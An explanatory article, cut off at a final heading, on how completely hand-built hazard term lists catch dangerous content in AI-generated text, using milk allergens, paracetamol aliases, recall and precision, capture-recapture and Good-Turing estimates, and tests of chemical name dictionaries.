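# How complete hand-built lists of hazard terms can be when screening AI-generated text

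## What a hazard term list is and how it can miss

A hazard term list is a written list of names and phrases for dangerous substances, organisms or topics. When an entry appears in a text, it triggers a block, a warning or a review. Parents of children with food allergies take such lists to the supermarket, customs officers check shipping papers against them, and companies run them over the text that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, read and produce. A list is inexpensive, anyone can inspect it, and each decision can be traced to a particular entry. But a list only finds what somebody thought to write down, in roughly the form in which they wrote it, and dangerous things tend to have many names. People in several older fields faced the questions of how much hazardous text a hand-built list can catch and how much work it takes to keep one current before these questions came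 up again with language models.

Milk, which is harmless to most people, and the painkiller paracetamol illustrate the problem because public bodies and charities have published lists of terms for both.

### Names, entries and matching rules

An alias is another name for the same thing. Baskaran, Chirsir and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Chemical Data in the Environmental Sciences*, call these "synonyms" and include variant spellings, simplifications and abbreviations. Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, has about 150 aliases in *Acetaminophen*, a record in the chemistry database of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They range from the systematic name N-(4-hydroxyphenyl)acetamide to brand names such as Calpol, Doliprane and Tylenol. The record also lists about 50 products that mix paracetamol with other ingredients.

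Even the NIST record has gaps. In *Acetaminophen*, a consumer page, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that prescription labels may shorten the name to Acetaminoph, Acetaminop, Acetamin or Acetam, none of which is in the NIST record. PubChem's *Acetaminophen* (2004), from the chemical database of the US National Institutes of Health, lists only 20 indexing terms in one section, but they include Acephen, Acetaco and the misspelling Acetominophen, which NIST lacks. Such gaps matter because a patient who knows "Tylenol" but not "APAP" cannot follow the FDA's advice against taking two products with acetaminophen at once, and too much acetaminophen can cause fatal liver failure.

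A derivative is a different thing made from the listed item or closely related to it. Casein, the main protein in milk, and whey, the liquid left when milk curdles, are derivatives of milk rather than other names for it.

A family definition is an entry that covers every member of a group by a rule instead of naming each one. US food law has such a rule for milk. Under FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Food Allergens, Including the Food Allergen Labeling Requirements* (2025), the major allergens include milk and any ingredient that contains protein derived from it. The FDA counts the milk of goats, sheep and other ruminants, as well as milk protein produced by genetically engineered yeast. The scope of a family definition can also change while the word on the list stays the same. For example, the FDA confirms in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that it has widened its interpretation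 of "milk".

A canonical identifier is one agreed code or name to which many aliases can be converted. One such code for paracetamol is 103-90-2, the registry number that the American Chemical Society assigned to it. Another is its InChI, which a program computes from the molecule's structure. According to *InChI, the IUPAC International Chemical Identifier*, one of the code's main features is that it comes out the same for structures drawn in reasonably different styles. If software first converts Tylenol, APAP and Doliprane to 103-90-2, the hazard term list needs only one entry for paracetamol, although registry numbers also have limits.

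A matching rule sets how software compares the text with the list. An exact-word rule matches an entry only as a whole word. A part-of-word rule also matches it inside longer words, so "casein" matches "caseinate". A similarity rule allows small differences such as a misspelling, and a structure rule compares molecules instead of their names. The choice of rule matters even when every writer is careful. Baskaran and colleagues point out that chemists may give one compound several correct names, and that an exact text match fails unless the names in the database and the query are identical.

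### Three kinds of miss

An unlisted alias is a gap in vocabulary, where the list covers the substance but not the name used in the text. The remedy is to add the missing name, or to convert names to a canonical identifier before comparing them with the list. Conversion still requires somebody to record that "Acetamin" means 103-90-2. Systematic chemical names are a partial exception, because software can work out a structure from the name by rule, which it cannot do for a brand name such as "Calpol".

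Adding more names for milk to a list doesn't help it catch a milk derivative that isn't listed. Casein is a different substance from milk, so even a perfect converter would turn the word into a code that is correctly absent from a list containing only milk. A definition of the milk family helps, together with knowledge of what belongs to it, but that knowledge may not be in the text. Lactose, the sugar in milk, often contains residual milk protein, and the FDA then requires the label to declare milk. A manufacturer who can show that its lactose is free of protein need not declare it. Because the ingredient is called "lactose" in both cases, whoever writes the list has to decide in advance whether to risk flagging lactose that is protein-free or missing lactose that isn't. Expert bodies have decided differently. St. Louis Children's Hospital's *How to Read a Food Label* (2017) includes lactose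 among the ingredients to avoid, as does the milk list of FARE, a US food allergy charity, but the lists in the Government of Canada's *Milk* (2017) leave it out.

Some texts describe the hazard without naming it. A recipe might tell the cook to curdle the contents of the farmer's pail, strain it and keep what runs through the cloth. The liquid is whey, but no word in the instruction belongs on a list of milk terms. A list can't include every possible description, and adding the ordinary words they use would flag far too many recipes. Catching these descriptions requires something that responds to meaning, either a human reader or a classifier, which is a trained model that judges a text by learned features instead of looking up terms. Classifiers also make mistakes, which are harder to trace than a missing list entry.

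The three kinds of miss can overlap. If "casein" is on the list but the rule matches only exact words, the screen misses "sodium caseinate", a derivative. A looser matching rule would catch it without a new entry, but would still miss "ghee".

### Recall and precision

Two fractions describe how well a screen works. Both come from research on search engines. University of Glasgow's *Evaluation*, a textbook chapter on information retrieval, has recall as the share of relevant material that a system retrieves and precision as the share of retrieved material that is relevant. For a hazard screen, "relevant" means truly hazardous and "retrieved" means flagged:

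Recall = hits / (hits + misses)

Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

A hit is a hazardous item that the screen flags, a miss is a hazardous item that it lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless item that it flags. Coverage is another word for recall. Blocking or removing harmless text because of false alarms is usually called over-blocking.

False alarms arise because a text can contain a listed word without being about the hazard. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge describe a speech that had at its "heart" an "attack" on the wine lobby. The speech matches a search about wine and heart attacks very well but is of no use to the person searching. Aliases also cause false alarms. The NIST record lists Momentum, Vanquish and Quiet World as names of paracetamol or of products that contain it, and a program that flagged every "momentum" would mostly find physics and sports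 reports.

Neither precision nor recall means much alone. The online textbook of Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group notes that a system can always reach a recall of 1 by retrieving everything. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, doesn't help either when hazards are rare, because if one text in 10,000 is hazardous, a screen that flags nothing is right 99.99% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the F measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With equal weights, it equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and it stays low if either one is low.

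Precision is also lower when hazardous texts are rare, and small tests hide this. Suppose that 100 texts in a million are hazardous, and that a list catches 90 of them while flagging 1% of the harmless ones. Its recall is 90%, but it also produces 9,999 false alarms, so its precision is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%. A reviewer would have to read more than a hundred harmless texts for every hazardous one.

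### A list of six terms and ten recipe lines

This example uses a six-term list (milk, butter, cream, cheese, whey, casein), a rule that matches exact words regardless of capitalization, and ten invented recipe lines, each counted as a separate item.

| Line | Text | Milk ingredient? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warm 200 ml of whole milk in a pan. | Yes | Hit |
| 2 | Stir a scoop of whey into the oats. | Yes | Hit |
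| 3 | Melt 50 g of butter over a low heat. | Yes | Hit |
| 4 | Dissolve the sodium caseinate in warm water. | Yes | Miss (derivative) |
| 5 | Brush the flatbread with ghee. | Yes | Miss (derivative) |
| 6 | Spoon the beurre noisette over the fish. | Yes | Miss (alias) |
| 7 | Skim off the thick layer that rose overnight in the farmer's pail. | Yes | Miss (description) |
| 8 | Melt the cocoa butter with the sugar. | No | False alarm |
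| 9 | Beat the egg whites with cream of tartar. | No | False alarm |
| 10 | Roast the butternut squash until soft. | No | Correct pass |

Beurre noisette is the French kitchen name for browned butter. Ghee, a fat made from milk, counts as a milk ingredient because, as the FDA notes, it often contains residual protein. A list with three hits, four misses and two false alarms has a recall of 3/7, or 43%, a precision of 3/5, or 60%, and an F measure of 0.5.

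The screen can be improved step by step. Matching parts of words catches "caseinate" but also flags the butternut squash. Adding "ghee" and "beurre" to the list catches lines 5 and 6. Adding exceptions for "cocoa butter" and "cream of tartar" removes two false alarms, since FARE and the Government of Canada list both as free of milk protein.

| Version of the screen | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
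|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six terms, exact word | 3 | 4 | 2 | 43% | 60% |
| Six terms, part of word | 4 | 3 | 3 | 57% | 57% |
| "Ghee" and "beurre" added | 6 | 1 | 3 | 86% | 67% |
| Two exceptions added | 6 | 1 | 1 | 86% | 86% |

The last row looks better than it is because whoever added the entries had already seen the ten lines, so the figures are weak evidence of how the list would do on an eleventh. No version catches line 7, and a recipe with kefir, a fermented milk drink, would get past all four. It would also get past the far longer lists from St. Louis Children's Hospital and FARE. Of the three published lists, only the Government of Canada's includes kefir, and the government notes that its lists "are not complete and may change".

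Recall also depends on the unit of counting. Mention-level recall counts individual names. The ten lines contain six names of milk ingredients, and the original screen finds three, so recall is 50%. Line 7 is left out because it contains no name, so this measure misses hazards that the text describes without naming. Document-level recall counts whole texts. If the ten lines belong to one recipe, a single hit flags it and recall is 100%. That may be the right measure for warning an allergic cook, but it is badly misleading for a program that has to remove every milk ingredient.

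### Where lists meet a language model

Developers can apply a list at three points. The first is before training, when they can drop each document that contains a listed term so that the model never learns from it. This filter can miss a hazardous document and leave it in the training set, or delete a harmless one by mistake, which users won't notice.

After training, developers can compare each reply with the list before the user sees it. Safety testers already use similar phrase lists to detect refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, tested two public-facing chatbots with 1,600 basic adversarial prompts and 33,600 harder variants. A tester can search each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I am sorry", run a classifier, or ask another language model to judge whether the chatbot refused.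 In the pilot, the model judges worked best because they picked up refusals that depended on nuance. The phrases indicate refusals, not hazards, and the paper gives no error rates for the phrase search, so this is only suggestive evidence about hazard lists.

Finally, a list can screen each request that an AI agent sends to a tool before the tool carries it out. An agent is a language model that can act through other software, such as a search engine or a shop's ordering system. Its requests are short, so they contain few words to match. A list of milk terms can match a long reply about cheese-making in dozens of places, but it can miss a grocery order that contains only a product number and a quantity.

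### Four practices and who writes the text

Evidence on how complete such lists are comes largely from four practices, and they differ in who writes the text.

People with food allergies, or their carers, check the ingredients on a package against terms they have memorised or printed out. The manufacturer writes the label, and US law requires it to name milk in plain words.

Governments publish control lists of chemicals whose sale or export they restrict, and suppliers and officials check orders and shipping papers against these lists. The buyer or exporter who writes those papers must identify the goods truthfully, but a chemical may have several correct names.

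Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with databases of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or protein that screening rules treat as potentially dangerous. Because the order specifies the molecule as a string of letters, the company can screen the molecule itself without relying on what the customer calls it.

Online platforms check users' posts against blocklists of words. Users don't have to use standard vocabulary, and they may change their spelling once they learn which words the filter blocks.

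Text from a language model is most like the users' posts in this respect. The labelling duty covers packaged food but not a chatbot's recipes, whose wording depends on the training data and the user's request. A recipe requested in French will contain "beurre" rather than "butter". Because the writers of food labels had to make hazards clear to readers, the same list will probably have lower recall on generated recipes than on labels.

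## What theory says about the completeness of a list

A hand-built list can be complete only if the names people use for a hazard are few enough to write down, the compiler knows them all, and no new ones appear between the list's completion and the time the text is screened. Allergens in food law, chemical names and slang fail these conditions to different degrees.

### Allergens, chemicals and slang

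Allergens, as US law defines them, come closest to a hazard category that a list can cover completely. The statute lists nine foods and food groups: milk, eggs, peanuts, wheat, soybeans, sesame, fish, crustacean shellfish and tree nuts. FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Food Allergens* (2025) explains that the agency cannot change this list. Congress added sesame in 2021. The list is finite and public and seldom changes, but it is complete only as a legal category, since people have reported allergic reactions to more than 160 other foods.

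A reader checking a food label for milk needs to look for only one word, because the law requires manufacturers to use it. A label that lists whey must also say "milk", either in parentheses after the ingredient or in a separate "Contains" statement. Fish, shellfish and tree nuts take more words because the label must name the particular kind, such as cod, shrimp or almonds. Without these rules, the reader would also need to know every name for every ingredient made from these foods.

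Even when a statute's nine headings stay the same, what they cover can change. In January 2025 the FDA extended "eggs" to include those of ducks, geese, quail and other fowl, and stopped counting coconut and 11 other nuts as major allergens. It expects some packages to keep declaring coconut in the "Contains" statement for a few years, though new ones should not. Coconut used as an ingredient must still appear in the ingredient list, but firms may list natural coconut flavor simply as "natural flavor". Looking for the word in the "Contains" statement is therefore a less reliable way for shoppers to avoid coconut than it was before.

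Chemical names do not meet the first condition. *A scalable machine-learning approach to recognize chemical names within large text databases* (Wren, 2006) reports 24 written forms of one research compound, 8-(p-sulfophenyl)theophylline, in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical abstracts. Most differ in their hyphens and parentheses. Others have "sulpho" for "sulfo", or "rho" for the letter p, perhaps because a scanner misread it.

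Such variation is normal. Wren found variants for 490 (96%) of the 510 chemical names whose abbreviations authors had spelled out at least 50 times. Names that appeared more often in the literature had more forms, so reading more text tends to turn up more spellings. These figures leave out most true aliases, because Wren counted two forms as variants only if they shared an abbreviation and at least 75% of their characters. Chemists also keep making new compounds, so a reference list starts to go out of date as soon as it is compiled.

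The main difficulty with slang is that no one person knows all the words. In *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018) analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of in a category. One set asked 92 people for "bad words". The average person listed about 16, and together they produced 273. The first 10 people supplied 68 of these, and the first 20 supplied 113. A simple model of how quickly the number of new words fell as more people were asked estimated a total of 372, while a model that allowed for some words being much better known than others estimated 867. A text filter would need more entries than these estimates suggest, because the researchers merged spelling variants.

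Some informal vocabularies are less open. In another of the sets, 43 people who injected drugs named 92 kinds of recreational drug, and the same two models estimated totals of 101 and 115. None of these interviews measured how quickly words enter and leave use, but anyone can coin a slang word without having to register it.

### When naming follows rules

No list can include every systematic chemical name, because chemists build these names by rule. Peptides, which are chains of amino acids, are a harmless example. A chemist names a peptide by joining the names of its amino acids in order, so glycine followed by alanine is glycylalanine. With 20 common amino acids, there are 20 × 20 = 400 names for chains of two, 8,000 for chains of three, and about ten trillion for chains of ten. The rule sets no maximum length, so the number of possible names is unlimited.

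These names belong to different substances, most of which nobody has ever made. Spelling variants increase the number of names further. A name with ten independent choices between two forms, such as a hyphen or a space, has 2^10 = 1,024 possible spellings.

A family definition such as "any chain of two to ten amino acids" covers all those trillions of names in one line. The FDA similarly interprets "fish" in food law as jawless, bony and cartilaginous fish, from hagfish to skates.

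But somebody has to be able to apply the definition to the text. Software can check a peptide's systematic name against a definition because the name describes the peptide's structure. It can't tell from the word "grouper" that a grouper is a bony fish, so it needs a table of species names, which is another hand-built list with its own gaps. A table wouldn't work for lactose, because the word is the same whether or not the lactose still contains milk protein.

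A canonical identifier also shortens the list, but software must be able to interpret the names, and small irregularities can prevent that. Wren typed several common variants of the name 8-(p-sulfophenyl)theophylline into PubMed and Ovid, two search services for medical literature. The choice of variant affected both how many articles PubMed found and whether Ovid could link the name to the compound's official subject heading.

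Removing punctuation and spaces before the comparison fixes the hyphens but not "sulpho" or "rho". A similarity rule would accept those spellings, but it would also accept names that chemists use for different substances. L-alanine and D-alanine differ by one character and are mirror-image molecules. "Methyl" and "ethyl" also differ by one letter, as do "amine" and "amide". A rule loose enough to accept every typing error will therefore match the names of some different substances.

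Brand names, which no converter can work out by rule, are also hard for programs that learn what chemical names look like. Wren trained one on the letter patterns of about 194,000 database entries. It recognized about 93% of chemical terms without a dictionary, so it could pick out names that no list contained. But Wren expected it to do much worse on trade names such as Texas Red, the better-known name of the dye Sulforhodamine-101, because companies design them to sound like ordinary words. The program also identifies a word only as a chemical, while a hazard screen needs to know which chemical it is.

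### Estimating what two lists both lack

Nobody can directly count the names that they have failed to think of, but the overlap between two independent lists gives an indication. Suppose that one person writes down 40 milk terms and another writes down 30, and that 24 terms are on both lists. The second person found 24 of the first person's 40 terms, or 60%. If that person found 60% of all milk terms too, then 30 is 60% of the total, and the total is 50. In general:

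Estimated total = (length of list A × length of list B) / number of shared terms

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different terms, which is 92% of 50. The method that *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses to estimate unreported deaths can also estimate how many terms both people missed. It multiplies the number of cases found only in one source by the number found only in the other, then divides by the number found in both. For the milk terms, that gives 16 × 6 / 24 = 4.

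Everything depends on the overlap, as the table shows for lists of 40 and 30 terms.

| Shared terms | Estimated total | Terms on either list | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 83% |
| 24 | 50 | 46 | 92% |
| 28 | 43 | 42 | 98% |

The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small, so statisticians often use Chapman's version, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses it to estimate how many infections the authorities miss. For the milk terms, Chapman's version gives (41 × 31 / 25) − 1 = 49.8, almost the same as the original estimate.

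The method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals. According to Laska, in *The use of capture–recapture methods in public health*, it was first used in 1662 to estimate the population of London, and Laplace worked out the mathematics about 150 years later. Petersen applied it to Danish fish in 1896. Lincoln (1930) used ducks as an example in *Calculating Waterfowl Abundance on the Basis of Banding Returns*. If biologists band 5,000 ducks and hunters return 600 of the bands the next season, hunters have shot about 12% of the banded ducks. If hunters shot 5 million ducks altogether, those should also be about 12% of the population, so the population is roughly 42 million. The banded ducks correspond to one list, the ducks shot to the other, and the banded ducks that were shot to the terms on both lists.

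In 1949 Sekar and Deming applied the idea to written records as a way to estimate births and deaths in India. The All India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health, where Sekar had been a professor, describes the method as comparing two systems, such as a sample survey and the official register.

Laska names four assumptions behind the calculation. For word lists, the first is that the vocabulary doesn't change between the making of the two lists. The second is that we can tell when two entries are the same term, which isn't always obvious with pairs like "whey" and "whey powder". The third is that a term's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other, and the fourth is that every term is equally easy to think of.

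Words almost never meet the last of these conditions. Suppose there are 100 milk terms, of which 50 are ordinary kitchen words and 50 are technical or foreign names that neither person has ever come across. If one person remembers 80% of the kitchen words and the other independently remembers 60%, their lists will have about 40 and 30 terms, with 24 shared. The formula again gives a total of 50 and a coverage of 92%, but the true coverage is 46%, and they could not detect the error from the three counts.

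The method can give too low a total with real lists. When Weller and colleagues applied it to the lists from the first two people in their study of fruit names, it gave an estimate of 45 fruits, but the study's 33 participants named 62 in all. A model that used all 33 lists and allowed for some fruits being better known than others gave an estimate of 73.

Epidemiologists have a related problem when their sources are not independent. *Legionnaires' disease*, a study of case reports in the Belgian region of Wallonia, compared official notifications with a list from microbiologists who were legally obliged to notify the authorities. A case on one list was therefore more likely to be on the other, which would make the estimated total too low and the reporting look more complete than it was. The estimate can also be too high, as when a second compiler deliberately looks for terms the first one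 lacks and so reduces the overlap.

With only two lists, neither independence nor equal chances of capture can be tested directly. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which deals with deaths at work in Norway, repeats this warning. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources, because assessing the dependence between two sources requires a third. The Bohol researchers found that two of their three sources were highly interdependent, so they merged those two and compared the result with church records.

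The same precautions make sense for hazard terms. A dairy chemist and a pastry cook are a better pair than two cooks, and if one published list borrows from another, the two should count as one. Even then, 50 is safer as a minimum than as a best guess, because people tend to think of the same common words.

### How often the next name will be new

A different method starts from text instead of from people's memories. The British mathematician Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, gave a formula for the chance that the next animal a biologist catches will belong to a new species, and credited the central idea to Alan Turing. Good noted that it applies to vocabulary too. In terms of names:

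Chance that the next mention uses a new name ≈ names seen exactly once / all mentions seen

Suppose somebody collects 1,000 mentions of milk ingredients and finds 30 names that each occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate is then that about 3% (30/1,000) of future mentions will use a name that isn't in the collection. A list of every name collected should catch the other 97%.

Of the 1,000 mentions, 30 have a name that occurs nowhere among the other 999, so a mention picked at random has a 3% chance of being new compared with the rest. The next mention to arrive should have nearly the same chance of being new.

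A thousand mentions may give only a rough estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, where n is the number of mentions. With 1,000 mentions, the typical error is therefore up to 2.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 3% estimate. With 100,000 mentions, it falls to up to 0.25 percentage points.

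Even a small error in percentage points can be large in proportion. If the estimate is 0.1% and the truth is 0.3%, the list will miss 3,000 mentions in a million instead of 1,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof by Mossel and Ohannessian that no estimator can reliably keep this proportional error small for every possible distribution, however large the sample. If no name in the sample occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, but there may still be names left to find.

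The sample also has to resemble the text that the list will screen. A collection from English food labels is a poor guide to French recipes. Whoever builds the collection must find the mentions without using the list, since a search for listed names will never turn up an unlisted one. And a writer who picks unusual names to get past a filter draws on a different vocabulary from everybody else, so the 3% no longer applies.

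A list can cover 97% of uses while containing far fewer than 97% of the names. Efron and Thisted (1976) counted 31,534 different words in Shakespeare's works, 14,376 of which occur only once. They estimated that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 more, so a list of every word in the works would contain at most about 47% of his vocabulary. The works total about 885,000 words, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next word is new is 14,376/885,000, or 1.6%. The same list would therefore cover about 98% of word uses in a newly discovered play of the same kind.

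Efron and Thisted could give only a minimum because, as they point out, no upper bound is possible. There could always be a huge number of words so rare that hardly any would turn up in a sample of that size. A compiler can therefore estimate fairly well how many future uses a list will miss, but can't show from a sample that the list contains every name.

A single entry can cover much of a chemical name's use. Wren found that the most common spelling of a name made up 71% of its recorded uses on average, though this varied a lot between names. Some words also recur across the lists that people write. In the study of bad words by Weller and colleagues, 25 words were each named by at least four of the first 20 people. The first ten people had supplied all 25, but fewer than a tenth of the 867 words that the larger model estimated.

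Whether to judge a list by the share of uses it covers or by the number of names it misses depends on the screen's purpose. A list that covers most uses may be enough to warn cooks about milk in ordinary recipes, especially since a long recipe may name several milk ingredients and the screen needs to recognize only one. If missing even one name could cause serious harm, the number of missing names matters more, and compilers know less about that number than about the share of uses covered.

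### The price of rare and short entries

Each name added to a list brings some true hits and some false alarms, and the share of false alarms tends to rise as the list grows. Suppose a list catches 900 of 1,000 texts that involve milk and also flags 100 that don't. Its recall and precision are both 90%. The compiler then adds "quark", a fresh cheese that shares its name with a subatomic particle. If the new entry flags two milk recipes that the list had missed and 40 physics articles, recall rises to 90.2% and precision falls to 902/1,042, or 87%.

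Adding a term raises a list's precision only if the share of true hits among the texts it newly flags is higher than the list's existing precision. Common names often pass this test. The name of a rare cheese is more likely to fail if it has other meanings, because texts that use it in those senses can outnumber the few that mean the cheese. "Caseinate" is also uncommon, but it has no everyday meaning outside chemistry and food, so adding it produces almost no false hits.

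Short entries cause more false alarms because short strings of letters turn up by chance more often. In random text, a given three-letter string begins at one position in 17,576 (26^3), and a given six-letter string at one in about 309 million. Real words are less random and share many parts. For example, "acetam", a label abbreviation for acetaminophen, appears inside "levetiracetam", the name of an epilepsy drug. An exact-word rule avoids that false alarm but doesn't help with "APAP", which stands for both acetaminophen and a type of breathing machine used to treat sleep apnea.

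In a large collection of text, many false alarms are repeats of the same few words. When Wren ran the program on text from *War and Peace*, it wrongly labelled 7,697 words as chemicals, but only 480 of them were distinct. A short list of exceptions can therefore remove many false alarms, although someone then has to maintain two lists.

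## Chemical name dictionaries tested on annotated text

Researchers can directly test what share of chemical names a list catches. Experts mark every chemical name in a set of texts. Software then searches the same texts for the entries in a dictionary, which in this field means a list of chemical names, each linked to the compound it stands for. The researchers count hits, misses and false alarms, usually for every occurrence of a name, so these tests measure mention-level recall.

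### Two dictionaries and 100 abstracts

Hettne, Williams and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic vs. manual curation of a multi-source chemical dictionary*, compared a manually checked dictionary of chemical names with an automatically built one. The first was an extract from ChemSpider, an online database whose users propose and correct names while senior curators check their work. The extract contained only manually approved names, about 161,000 of them for 84,000 compounds. The second, Chemlist, had 1.7 million names for 279,000 compounds. A program had merged it from eight public sources, and nobody had checked the merged entries.

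The test texts were 100 MEDLINE abstracts in which experts had marked 1,206 chemical names. A match counted as a hit only if it began and ended exactly where the marked name did. After cleaning, the hand-checked ChemSpider dictionary had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.19 (about 230 of the marked names), while the larger Chemlist had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.40 (about 480 names).

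Merging the two dictionaries produced one with 317,275 compounds, nearly 39,000 more than Chemlist alone, but changed precision and recall by less than one percentage point. The two had 45,361 compounds in common, and the capture–recapture formula uses that overlap to estimate a total of about 516,000 compounds, of which the merged dictionary would cover 61%. ChemSpider's full online database already held more than 23 million, so the estimate was more than 40 times too low, probably because both dictionaries were more likely to include well-known compounds. That bias also explains how a dictionary with little more than 1% of known compounds could find 40% of the names in the abstracts.

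Precision counts every false alarm equally, but some were less serious than others. ChemSpider had 33 false alarms, and 21 of them were fragments of longer chemical names, such as "beta-cyclodextrin" in "hydroxypropyl beta-cyclodextrin". A researcher who wants to know exactly which compound an abstract mentions would count such a match as an error, but it might help a hazard screen, since the longer name often belongs to a derivative of the matched compound. Chemlist had 232 false alarms, and 79 of them were chemicals, such as protein drugs, that the experts had deliberately left unmarked.

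### Which names the dictionaries missed

Recall varied greatly with the type of name.

| Type of name | Example | Number marked | ChemSpider recall | Chemlist recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common name | aspirin | 414 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Systematic name | 2-acetoxybenzoic acid | 391 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Abbreviation | DMSO | 161 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Family name | iodopyridazines | 99 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Part of a name | hexa-acetyl | 92 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
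| Formula | (CH3)2SO | 49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Chemlist's overall recall of 0.40 therefore combines good results for common names with poor results for everything else. Many of the abstracts were chosen because a program detected a systematic name in them, so such names are probably more frequent there than in ordinary abstracts. In text with only common names, Chemlist's recall might be closer to 0.80.

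To find out why the dictionaries missed names, Hettne and colleagues examined up to 25 misses of each type, leaving out parts of names. Of the 125 Chemlist misses in this sample, 87 were names that the dictionary had never contained. Another 25 had been in the dictionary, but a rule against ambiguous names had rejected them. The remaining 13 had various causes, including mistakes by the experts and software that split the text in the wrong place. For ChemSpider, 122 of the 125 names were not in the dictionary.

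Many of these names were in ChemSpider's online database, which was much larger than the hand-checked extract and growing quickly. When the researchers searched it in August 2009, six months after taking the extract, they found 20 of the 25 missed common names and 10 of the 25 abbreviations, but only 3 of the 25 systematic names.

They then looked at the other 22 systematic names one by one. Ten involved problems with the marking, such as two chemicals marked as one or a family name marked as a single compound. In eight cases, the name in the abstract was too vague or irregular for a chemist to draw a definite structure. Three compounds were in the database under other names, and one was absent. A more diligent compiler of single compounds could have filled only these last four gaps.

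The annotators agreed with each other on where names begin and end only to an F measure of 0.80, so no dictionary could have scored a perfect 1 on this test, and differences of a few points between dictionaries mean little. But the eight badly written names would still be misses for a hazard screen, because a badly written name can refer to a real substance.

### Spelling and punctuation

Nearly all frequently used chemical names have variant spellings, but variants are less common among chemical names overall. Wren found an average of 1.26 spelling variants per name among 12,155 chemical names that authors had defined with an abbreviation. The variants were very unevenly distributed, and only 36% of the names had any. Norepinephrine, for example, appears very often in MEDLINE but varies little because its name has few parts.

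A newer count also suggests that chemical names vary only modestly within a limited body of text. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (Leaman, Islamaj and Lu, 2026) reports an average of 2.42 written forms per chemical concept in a collection of 150 full articles. The count includes aliases as well as spelling variants, but only those that occur in these articles.

Software can ignore differences in punctuation, but this helped little in one test. Hettne, Stierum and colleagues (2009), in *A dictionary to identify small molecules and drugs in free text*, the paper that introduced Chemlist, tried a standard program that removes punctuation, reduces words to their base form and sorts them alphabetically. Recall rose by one percentage point and precision fell by one. All the additional hits were errors in which the software mistook the name of a family of compounds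 for that of a single compound, such as "diphenols" for "diphenol".

Splitting words at every hyphen, comma and bracket lowered precision from 0.67 to 0.42, mainly because the software now matched fragments of longer names. Recall stayed at 0.40. The same change hardly affected a dictionary of gene names, so a matching rule that suits one kind of term can work poorly for another.

### Removing ambiguous terms

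Both dictionaries initially contained entries that were correct but useless for searching text, such as "T" for tritium, a form of hydrogen. To clean them, the researchers first applied rules that deleted entries consisting of a single character or a number, entries that included a dose, and entries with words such as "unspecified". They then ran each dictionary over 100,000 random abstracts and deleted ordinary English words from the 500 most frequent matches.

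The third step, disambiguation, applied to short names and to names shared by several compounds. For example, "BAP" can stand for two different chemicals or for the British Association of Psychotherapists. The software accepted such a name only if the same abstract contained another name for the compound or a distinctive word from one of its longer names.

| After each step | ChemSpider precision | ChemSpider recall | Chemlist precision | Chemlist recall |
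|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Deletion rules | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| English words deleted | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Disambiguation | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Even the hand-checked dictionary needed cleaning, because its curators had checked whether each name was right for its compound but not whether it had other meanings in ordinary text. The first two cleaning steps barely reduced recall, but disambiguation lowered Chemlist's recall by six percentage points. Based on the rounded scores, disambiguation removed roughly 220 false alarms and 70 correct hits. It affected abbreviations most, causing 12 of the 25 missed abbreviations in the sample. The F measure was 0.50 both before and after disambiguation, so whether the step is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

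The deletion rules came from a larger project that also tried to add names automatically. In *Rewriting and suppressing UMLS terms for improved biomedical term identification*, Hettne, van Mulligen and colleagues (2010) tested nine rules for rewriting terms and eight for suppressing them on 17.7 million MEDLINE records. The terms came from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a US government collection of more than 100 medical vocabularies. A typical rewriting rule turns "Failure, Renal" into "Renal Failure", the form that authors use.

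The researchers recommended five rewriting rules, but together these increased the number of different terms found by only 2.8%. Suppressing terms had a much larger effect. Single characters and numbers had produced 1.9 billion of the 4 billion matches before suppression. The collection's size was also a poor guide to its usefulness, since only 24% of its 2.7 million original terms appeared in the records.

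Some plausible rules did harm. Deleting the final bracketed word from "Controls (Instrument)" left "Controls", which matched 609,492 times. A rule that suppressed terms of more than five words would have removed useful terms in 95 of 100 sampled cases. People therefore had to check each rule's effects before trusting it. When the researchers applied the suitable rules to their chemical dictionary, precision doubled and recall hardly changed. Such rules can reduce false alarms with little effort, but they can't supply names that the sources lack.

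### Adding more names

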